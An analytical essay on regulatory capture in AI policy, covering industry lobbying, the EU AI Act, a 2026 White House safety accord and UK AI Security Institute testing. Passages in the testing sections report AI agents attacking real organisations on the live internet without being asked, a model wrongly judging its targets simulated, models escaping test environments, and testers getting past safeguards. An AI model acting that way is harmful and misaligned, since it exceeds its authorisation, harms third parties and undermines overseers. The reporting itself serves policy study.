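The modern theory of regulatory capture comes from George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In 1971 he argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and benefits from how it works, rejecting the idea that governments regulate only to correct market failures. One of his examples was American states' limits on the weight of lorries, which protected railways from competition. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although most people now associate it with him.

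Suppose that each year a rule costs 100 million customers $1 each and brings five companies $15 million each (these numbers are invented). Society has a net loss of $25 million a year. But no customer will bother to fight the rule over $1, while each company can profitably spend millions on lobbyists.

Stigler thought that one could work out the true purpose of a rule from its effects, by finding out who gains. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that nearly every rule leaves somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They ask for three things before anyone speaks of capture:

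- an account of the public interest, specific enough that others could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A motive for regulatory capture does not prove that capture occurred. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. He wrote that it "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while the supervision was almost entirely nominal. Scholars have quoted this letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it proves only that one interested observer expected them to.

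The public-interest baseline is the hardest part of the test because people disagree about what that interest is. According to *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, this is why scholars have not found an objective way to identify capture. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using statutes as the baseline, so that capture means pulling policy away from what the legislature intended. That works well for an agency that enforces an old law, but often no statute covers advanced AI yet, so anyone who alleges capture has to defend some other baseline.

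Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system, and weak if the rules still do some good but less than they should. Stigler worried mostly about rules that keep competitors out. An industry can also weaken rules that cost it money, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. This distinction affects the remedy, because abolishing a regulator would give an industry seeking weaker rules what it wanted.

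Much of what companies do to influence governments is not regulatory capture, because it doesn't move policy away from the public interest. Suppose a developer urges a government to require strong protection for model weights. The rule would protect the developer's most valuable property, but it would also make it harder for criminals and hostile states to steal a dangerous model. This is good advice, however much the developer gains from it. Now suppose officials plan to send inspectors, and the developer persuades them to take its word that the weights are safe. If inspections would have been worthwhile, that looks like capture, though a failed attempt to prevent them would only have been lobbying.

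### How AI companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most careful study of how regulatory capture might happen in AI. The researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Most of the experts worked in American government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and four of the interviews were with Europeans. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that builds general-purpose models, and they kept the interviewees anonymous. After asking about the goals of regulation, the interviewer showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two researchers then independently coded the transcripts.

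| Mechanism | What the industry does | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steers which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbies, briefs and socialises with policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Pays for research or supplies the computing power for it | 10 |
| Information management | Withholds some facts and publicises others | 9 |
| Status | Benefits from the prestige of its executives and engineers | 7 |
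| Media capture | Influences the coverage that policymakers see | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Gives money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Sends officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delays or disrupts formal processes | 1 |

Agenda-setting came first for reasons relevant to diplomacy. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly warn policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. Companies also publish their own rules before governments have any. One interviewee said that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments of 2023 had "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. A company's draft may be a useful starting point when a government has none, but officials will then mostly discuss changes to that draft.

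Most of the interviewees worried about weak rules or none. The usual accusation against AI companies, which follows Stigler, is instead that they want heavy regulation to shut out smaller rivals. Only three interviewees discussed using regulation to affect competition, and one of them said barriers to entry are beside the point "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

The counts show how many interviews raised each mechanism as important, not how often companies use it or how well it works. The interviewer also showed people a list, which probably influenced their answers. Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy. Interviewees named 14 goals for regulation, and only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview, so even a small group of specialists would struggle to agree on a baseline.

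Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reach a much harsher conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases in 100 articles about four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common patterns included arguments that regulation stifles innovation, and contentious readings of copyright, privacy and competition law. The count is good evidence that the industry tries hard to influence policy around international summits. But a company that argues regulation stifles innovation may be right. To establish capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, one would still have to show for each case that policy changed for the worse as a result.

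### When the channel is a head of government

Engineers, lawyers and economists usually review a rule that starts in a ministry, and other ministries often do too. Any of them may notice a loophole. A chief executive who makes an informal agreement with a president may have to persuade only the president, who is busy and rarely a specialist.

Lobbying over a private lunch or a phone call to the White House leaves little for outsiders to check. By contrast, an American agency that wants to make a rule generally has to publish a proposal, then invite and consider public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used this record to test whether industry floods regulators with technical evidence. It analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than other comments of the same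 length, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know.

Prestige probably also influences national leaders more than regulatory staff. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that elected officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". A president who wants to look modern may gain a lot from a photograph with Altman, while an engineer at a regulator gains little. A leader and a few executives can also settle a text in days, whereas the EU took more than three years to turn its first draft of the AI Act into law, which gave everyone time to object. That speed is valuable in an emergency but risky when nobody outside the room has read the text.

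It is uncertain whether access to a leader makes a company's influence stronger. A president answers to voters and hears from unions, generals, churches and rival industries, whereas an obscure agency may hear from hardly anyone except the companies it regulates. Carpenter and Moss think that deregulation with voters' approval is less likely to count as capture than the quiet weakening of rules inside an agency. Leaders can also turn against companies, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. But access to a leader clearly makes a company's influence harder to trace, which is a problem for a test that requires evidence of cause.

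### Twelve companies and a treaty

The 1994 Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) is the best-documented case of an industry getting what it wanted into an international agreement. It requires World Trade Organization members to meet minimum standards for protecting patents, copyright and trade marks. Patents must last at least 20 years and be available for medicines, which many developing countries had previously refused to patent.

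The political scientist Susan Sell traced the origins of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, in *Private Power, Public Law* (2003). In 1986 the heads of the drug company Pfizer and the computer company IBM helped to found the Intellectual Property Committee, a group of about a dozen large American firms. Pfizer's chief executive, Edmund Pratt, also chaired the official committee that advised the US president on trade negotiations. The firms disliked negotiating through the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, because developing countries held a majority there and it could not punish anyone. They wanted to move the negotiations to the world trade talks, where the United States could offer access to its market in return for stronger patents and countries that broke the rules would risk trade sanctions.

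The committee persuaded business federations in Europe and Japan to press their own governments, and in 1988 the three groups published a joint draft of the rules they wanted. Meanwhile, the US government threatened countries that had weak patent laws, and that year it put punitive tariffs on Brazilian goods because Brazil did not grant patents on medicines. The committee's adviser, Jacques Gorlin, later told Sell that the committee got 95% of what it wanted, apart from the long transition periods for developing countries. Sell concludes that, in effect, "twelve corporations made public law for the world."

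Other accounts give governments a larger role. The US government was worried about the trade deficit and had its own reasons to protect industries in which Americans led, and Sell agrees that the firms succeeded partly because officials were receptive. Many developing countries accepted TRIPS because it came in a package that also promised better access to rich countries' markets for farm goods and textiles, and because they hoped common rules would stop unilateral American threats. In *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (2015), a WTO collection edited by Jayashree Watal and Antony Taubman, former negotiators describe bargaining in which developing countries won concessions. For example, the final text does not limit the grounds on which a government may let a local firm make a patented product without the owner's consent.

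The industry's intent and actions are unusually clear. The companies also influenced the choice of forum and the first drafts, even if governments settled the final terms. The baseline for judging capture is harder to set, because Carpenter and Moss had in mind national regulators that serve one public, while TRIPS affected many. It may have served Americans well, through royalties and jobs, while raising the price of medicines in India. In 2001, during the AIDS epidemic, WTO members declared that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health, which suggests that the original text had left too much doubt. TRIPS looks like capture if judged by the interests of everyone it binds, but much less so if judged by the interests of Americans alone.

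A government can serve its own citizens and still help its companies shape a treaty at other countries' expense. In *The Silicon Valley Effect*, Arun (2025) argues that AI companies already influence domestic laws and treaties in ways that protect their products from regulation, and that scholars who study one country at a time miss this. Countries without a frontier developer should also examine who chooses the forum, since the executives at Évian favoured new bodies under American leadership.

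### OpenAI and the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. In 2022, governments and members of the European Parliament considered amendments that would have treated many such models as "high-risk". The Act uses this category for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and requires their makers to manage risks, keep detailed documentation and allow for human oversight.

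In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper opposing this approach. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, then its best-known language model, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. *Time* obtained the paper from the Commission through a freedom-of-information request, and Billy Perrigo revealed it in the magazine in June 2023. By then Altman was touring the world and calling for regulation. The version of the Act that Parliament adopted that month did not treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. It gave their makers separate duties, including assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material. OpenAI said it had commented at policymakers' request.

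OpenAI certainly acted deliberately, but whether policy moved away from the public interest depends on the baseline. The final Act of 2024 is more lenient than the strictest amendments of 2022 but stricter than the Commission's original draft, because it requires makers of the most powerful models to test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. There is also a good public-interest argument for OpenAI's position. A single model has thousands of uses, most of them harmless, and rules that suit a hiring tool may not suit the model underneath it. However, a company that buys access to a model and builds a hiring tool on it cannot easily find or fix faults inside the model, so moving duties away from the developer may leave nobody able to carry them out.

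There is also little evidence that OpenAI's lobbying caused Parliament's choice. Google and Microsoft made similar arguments, so Parliament might have chosen the same way without OpenAI. The EU's governments evidently were not convinced at once, since their joint position of December 2022, three months after OpenAI's paper, still would have extended high-risk requirements to general-purpose models. OpenAI's lobbying therefore counts as influence, or at least an attempt at it, but capture remains unproven. The episode does show why the public record matters, because without the Commission's duty to release documents, outsiders would have known only about Altman's speeches in favour of regulation.

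Europe's own developers arguably came closer to capturing the AI Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues pointed to Cédric O, a former French digital minister who co-founded Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company. Parliament resisted and most of the duties survived, although developers that publish their models openly are exempt from some.

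### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump had that day ordered federal agencies to use for AI. The executives, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. The text fills one page and the signatures another. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

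- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives all their reports.

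The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of test environments. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Zuckerberg reportedly came up with the idea. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to the state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the dinner and discussed it with him. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support among the other guests before the lunch at which they agreed to it. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration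 officials also helped with the text. All this comes from unnamed sources, but two newsrooms reported it independently. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

The accord set no penalties or timetable and created no new legal requirements. None of the four layers involves a government inspector. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, Mascellino reports. He also compared it to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

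On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. Still, the deadlines let outsiders check whether each company has hired an auditor on time, which they could not do in September.

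A company that drafts its own voluntary promise has no regulation to capture, so the charge of regulatory capture makes sense only if the accord replaced something stronger. One candidate is the national AI regulator that the White House was planning in August, modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) repeats a Business Insider report that Zuckerberg raised objections in a phone call with Trump that month. Trump had placed the call. Zuckerberg argued that the body's appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach, but did not ask him to drop the plan.

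If that regulator is the baseline, and the White House drops it because the accord exists, this would be a good example of corrosive capture. The accord would then do for AI companies roughly what Olney thought the railway commission could do for the railways. The industry's action is unusually well documented for a deal of this kind, but policy has not shifted so far. The plan was reportedly still under consideration in early September, and Trump was still talking about a board on the day he signed. It would also be hard to show that the accord caused a shift, because Trump had long resisted new safety rules and might have let the plan lapse without any encouragement.

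The accord is a modest improvement on having no federal rules. It gives a company's board and an outside auditor more specific jobs than either the White House commitments of 2023 or the Seoul commitments of 2024 did.

Two other facts make people suspicious but prove little. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation gives Trump a motive to listen to Brockman, though by all accounts Zuckerberg wrote the draft. In a September poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. They may well be right, but the poll doesn't show which rule would serve them best.

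### What defenders of the companies reply

Some argue that AI companies must take part in making the rules because only they know their systems well. Wei and colleagues accept this and call some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. *Regulatory capture and quality* develops the point with a formal model in which an industry can spend money in two ways. One only wins over the regulator, while the other also produces information that improves the rules. If the regulator were wholly immune to influence, the industry would have less reason to produce that information and the public could end up worse off, so some risk of capture may be worth accepting.

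But the argument depends on what the companies choose to reveal. In nine of the 17 interviews, experts were concerned about companies managing information. One example was how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models. A government that cannot check what a developer tells it will not know whether the information is reliable or meant to promote the company's interests.

Defenders also point out that the companies are fierce rivals. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5 that led to the export order. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, though it concedes that large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage. It gives at least as much weight to the risk that other groups could sway a central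 AI regulator, such as teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose work AI threatens.

Rivalry between companies protects the public when a rule would help one at another's expense, but much less when it would cost all of them money. Pfizer and IBM had little in common apart from an interest in stronger intellectual property protection, which was enough to unite them behind the TRIPS agreement. The six signatories of the White House accord compete for customers, staff and chips, yet they agreed within about a week on a text without penalties.

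The companies' best evidence of good faith is that several have asked for binding rules. By July 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had each published a plan, all within five weeks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares the three. All of them call for outside testing of frontier models before release, a body that can limit access to models it finds too dangerous, and American leadership. Amodei prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block models from the start. Hassabis prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, whose reviews would be voluntary at first and might later become compulsory. Altman wants an American-led international forum that certifies countries as well as companies and uses access to models and markets to make them comply.

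Critics suspect Stigler's kind of capture here because large developers already have the lawyers and security teams that certification would require, and start-ups do not. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them, so legislators should mostly leave new technologies to the general law on fraud, contracts and injury. This would avoid the capture of an AI regulator by not creating one. But courts usually act after the damage is done, which is a poor fit for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The approach would also suit an industry that wanted no oversight.

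The three plans would burden the companies behind them to different degrees. Amodei's proposed agency could block Anthropic's next model, so his proposal is hard to explain as simply an attempt to avoid regulation, though it might still hurt smaller rivals more. He signed the voluntary accord two months later, but that did not commit him to giving up on a federal agency. Voluntary reviews would burden Google much less at first. Companies also risk little by making public proposals while no bill is close to passing, and Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The amendments that a company's lobbyists send to legislators once there is a bill are better evidence of what it wants, but Americans will see them only if somebody publishes them.

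## Effects on state capacity

Companies can more easily sway a government that cannot check their claims. Checking claims is part of state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. In AI, state capacity means being able to evaluate models, run public services on them, negotiate with the companies that supply them, and enforce rules against those companies. A deal with a frontier developer can strengthen one of these abilities and weaken another. If a tax office trains its staff to use a developer's chatbot, it may answer letters faster, but the government will then hesitate to ban the chatbot if the developer breaks the law.

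### Evaluating models

Evaluating a model means finding out what it can do, how it might go wrong, and how easily someone could get around its safeguards. To do this, a government needs access to the model, people who know how to test it, and computing power. A deal with an AI company can provide the access, and working with the newest models also keeps the testers' skills up to date.

The UK AI Security Institute is the best example of a government building this ability by cooperating with companies. Rishi Sunak's government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that developers' own safety research had no common standard, and that only governments could run some national security tests because these require very sensitive knowledge. For instance, a company's staff might not recognise a useful step towards a biological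 weapon if the relevant facts are classified.

The leading developers voluntarily let the AI Security Institute test their models before release. With "black-box" access, testers can only send prompts and read the answers. With "white-box" access, they can also examine the inside of the model, including its weights. "Grey-box" access lies in between. Companies are wary of granting deeper access because every outsider who has it is another possible route for theft. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* calls for common security arrangements to address this and other dangers. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, it tests models with some safety filters switched off and with access to the open internet, which shows more of what a model could do if misused.

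The government does not disclose many of the terms. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a question from January 2026 about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all provided their latest models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing. That month another minister told the House of Lords that the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026).

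In December 2025, the AI Security Institute found that the length of some hacking tasks that models can complete without human direction was doubling about every eight months, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The institute has since found that the doubling is getting faster.

In July 2026 the institute ran the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an AI agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet without being asked to. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid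 grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

The institute could hardly have learned this without the companies' cooperation. But the accident shows that a government that tests dangerous models must be able to contain them. It also needs a large budget. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A government that has access to a model but runs only cheap tests may therefore conclude that the model is safer than it is.

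### When access stops

The institute's access to developers' models has never been secure. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, members of Parliament were already worried about reports that it could not get some of the models developers had agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit to share.

It was unclear at first why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, but a likely explanation emerged later that month. Citing Politico, Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners.

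When a developer withholds a model from the UK's AI Security Institute before release, the institute can usually test it afterwards, as any customer could. It could not test Mythos 5.1 this way because Anthropic released the model only to a group of American organisations. The institute had agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes the agreement as a landmark, but it did not prevent the White House's request.

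Britain regained its access in October, after Narayan lobbied for it. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that Narayan was "very confident" of being able to test the latest models. But he also said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute kept its staff and methods throughout the dispute, but it had no right to use them on the newest models and still has none.

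### Running public services

Frontier models let governments do some things that they could not do before, or could do only slowly. Narayan said in October that two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in the government's defences. In Estonia, OpenAI has provided a version of ChatGPT for education to every secondary school, and more than 60% of teachers use it each week for tasks such as planning lessons and grading, according to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). Both figures come from sources with an interest in reporting success, and neither measures whether fewer attacks succeed or students learn more.

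A government that relies on its supplier's figures cannot easily tell whether it is getting value for money. It may also lose the skills to do the work itself or to change supplier. Britain's tax authority had this problem with Aspire, a contract under which one group of companies ran most of its computer systems from 2004. The systems were reliable, and the authority collected its taxes. But in 2014 the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, found that the authority had depended so heavily on the suppliers' technical expertise that it could not manage the contract well commercially.

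Companies now offer governments "sovereign" AI as a way to avoid this kind of dependence. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a brief published in July by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, is the widest survey of these offers. It covers public announcements by Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and OpenAI, and looks less systematically at smaller firms around the world. It counts only projects that carried the relevant label, so a data centre full of Nvidia chips does not count as an Nvidia "AI factory" unless Nvidia or its partner called it one.

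By June 2026, researchers had found AI factories, which are ready-made AI data centres often run by a local telephone company, in 25 countries. They had also found 18 projects under OpenAI for Countries. About half of these involved Stargate, six were only about education, and one, in Australia, was a separate investment in computing power. These figures count announced projects, and companies may deliver less than they announce. The researchers note that OpenAI had started to distance itself from large projects in Britain and Norway.

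They sort the cloud services that Microsoft, Google and AWS sell as "sovereign" into three tiers.

| Tier | Who runs the cloud | What the government gains | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The American company | Software controls that keep data in the country and can make it unreadable to the company | A company that must obey US law |
| 2 | Usually a local firm, using the American company's technology | Better legal protection against foreign demands for data | The American technology |
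| 3 | Local staff with security clearance, on site | A system that can keep working if the outside connection stops | American hardware and software, and the system may be less isolated than it seems |

France has two examples of tier 2. S3NS, which belongs mostly to the defence company Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French firms, uses Microsoft's. AWS has a separate European cloud staffed by EU residents, but AWS still owns it, so the legal protection is weaker.

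Meinhardt and colleagues' main conclusion is that these offers often change how a country depends on the companies without ending that dependence. A country that owns its AI factory would have to rewrite much of its software to replace Nvidia's chips with a competitor's. A government that uses OpenAI's models in a local data centre still cannot inspect or modify the underlying system. Even the smaller firms that advertise independence from the large American companies mostly use Nvidia's chips or adapt American models.

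The Stanford institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the four authors consults for Google. These ties call for some caution, though the main finding doesn't make the funders look good. The advice to accept some dependence on American suppliers suits the funders better, but it is also realistic, since no country outside the United States and China could soon replace all of those suppliers.

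Changing which foreign companies a country depends on can still be an improvement, because it may give the country more time if a supplier withdraws. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June 2026, its users lost the model within hours. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own Nvidia chips also depends on a foreign company, but if that company stopped deliveries, the hospital could keep running the model for years on the chips it already had. A government could therefore assess how long any "sovereign" product would keep working after its supplier left. Meinhardt and colleagues do not measure this, but they recommend open-weight models as one way to avoid lock-in to a single supplier.

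### OpenAI's argument against waiting

OpenAI responds to worries about dependence by arguing that countries lose more by adopting AI late. It says the biggest gains from earlier inventions, such as steam engines, came from using them widely. It sees a growing "capability overhang" in AI, a gap between what models can do and what most people use them for. It estimates this gap from how much reasoning its models do in response to users' requests. Among people who pay for the same ChatGPT plan, a heavy user uses seven times as much reasoning as a typical user. Users in leading countries use three times as much as users in lagging countries. If early users become more productive and the gains accumulate, countries that spend years building their own systems may never catch up.

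This argument is strong on capacity, because officials learn what a model is good for by working with it. A ministry that has never used AI models will probably write poor rules for them and sign poor contracts.

The evidence for the size of the loss is much weaker. A model can reason for a long time about a trivial question, so the measure does not show how much anyone benefited. OpenAI also cites a survey in which workers who used the more advanced features reported saving more time, but those workers may have jobs that suit AI better. The comparison between countries includes only people who pay for ChatGPT Plus. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam rank highest, ahead of much richer countries, and OpenAI acknowledges that this is likely because $20 a month is a lot of money there, so only keen users pay it. OpenAI also sells the product, so a government that used these figures to judge how far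 behind it is would be relying on a supplier to tell it how much to buy.

A country can adopt early without committing to one company. A school system could sign for a year, keep its teaching materials in a format that other models can read, and try a rival's product in some of its schools. It would learn nearly as much as it would by committing to one company, and it could still leave.

### Negotiating with suppliers

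To negotiate well with a supplier, a government has to know what the company can concede, what other customers got, and who in the company can decide. Governments learn much of this by making deals, but the knowledge is often scattered across agencies. If the health ministry buys cloud storage from a company, the education ministry buys its chatbots and the police ask it for data, each agency may know only about its own dealings, while the company knows about all three.

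In 2017, Denmark created the world's first technology ambassador post to build its capacity to deal with technology companies. It appointed Casper Klynge, a career diplomat and former ambassador to Indonesia, and gave him an office in Silicon Valley and staff in Copenhagen and Beijing. The Danish government reasoned that the largest technology companies now affected Danes at least as much as many foreign states did, so it should deal with them continuously, as it does with states. The ambassador's job is to get to know the companies, report home on their plans and present Denmark's position to them.

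Assessments of the results are mixed. Klynge and two colleagues, writing in *The Hague Journal of Diplomacy* in 2020, called the project a useful way to make technology a subject of foreign policy, but they were assessing their own work. A 2019 *New York Times* profile of Klynge reported that some companies had been more receptive than others and that the heads of the largest were hard to reach. The post's clearest success is that others have copied it. Several governments have since appointed technology envoys or sent diplomats to the San Francisco area, and the EU opened an office there in 2022.

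It is hard to name a decision that a large technology company changed because Denmark had an ambassador to the industry. The rules that constrain these companies in Denmark mostly come from the EU, where Denmark has one vote among 27. An ambassador probably helps Denmark use that vote well, since Danish officials hear early what the companies want and fear. That benefit is worth the price of a small embassy, but the ambassador alone did not give Denmark bargaining power, because a country also needs something that the company does not want to lose.

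Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, warns that Britain's scientific strengths "may not be sufficient" to gain reliable access to certain technologies (*UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*, Times Higher Education).

Governments also lose negotiators to the companies. Klynge left in 2020 to run Microsoft's government affairs in Europe. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, now leads OpenAI for Countries. Anthropic appointed Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to what Onwurah called "a global lobbying role". Clifford meant to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah objected to the appointment in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), because she saw a clear conflict of interest in his holding both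 posts.

People also move from AI companies into government. The AI Security Institute hired the researcher Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, and it could not do its work without people who have built AI models. But the two kinds of move affect negotiations differently. Much of the technical knowledge that researchers bring to government becomes outdated within a few years, whereas a former minister or ambassador who joins a company knows how the government makes decisions and how far it will give way, which changes slowly.

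### Enforcing rules

A government can enforce a rule only if it can detect a breach and has the legal power to act on it. Cooperation with companies helps with detection but gives a government no legal powers. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) praises the AI Security Institute and lists ten gaps in Britain's rules. The institute is not a regulator and has no statutory power to obtain a model. Companies have no general duty to report incidents, and nobody has adequate powers to restrict or stop a model's release.

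The last gap had already come up in the House of Lords in June. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, one member said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, that some of these might have revealed how to make dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both. Anthropic alone decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Its decision may have been right, because expert testers find a way past nearly every safeguard, and a developer that waited for a perfect one would never release anything.

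Narayan has defended voluntary testing but has not ruled out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The voluntary system has some advantages. Engineers may talk more freely to a research partner than to an inspector who can fine their employer, and the institute started work within months, whereas a law could have taken years.

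A law would also have limits. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. If Britain had had the same power in September, Anthropic would have faced a British order to give access to Mythos 5.1 and an American request to hold it back. It could have avoided the conflict by continuing not to offer the model in Britain. Such a power therefore works best on models that a company badly wants to sell in the country.

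Deals with developers can make enforcement harder. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill has a reason to soften its public criticism of them, although the British institute did publish an embarrassing account of Mythos 5's behaviour. A ministry that runs its services on a model cannot suspend the model without stopping its own work. The ministry may also be held responsible for the model's mistakes. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises British law for giving developers too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which can include ministries.

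On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, published a letter from the institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and that some might work inside the companies.

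In the hearing transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the MP Liam Byrne says that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Companies can have good reasons for redactions, such as protecting their security measures. But an expert inside a company would add little to the government's capacity if the company could decide what the expert reported to ministers.

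### What small states can do

A country the size of Iceland or Rwanda cannot pay for an equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute. But the institute publishes some of its testing software, so a small team elsewhere can run similar tests on any model it can get. In May 2026 Britain also signed a memorandum with Australia under which their institutes will share what they learn about models and may exchange staff, according to ADS Group's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks*. A small state could seek the same arrangement, but it would still have to trust Britain's judgement of models it had not tested itself.

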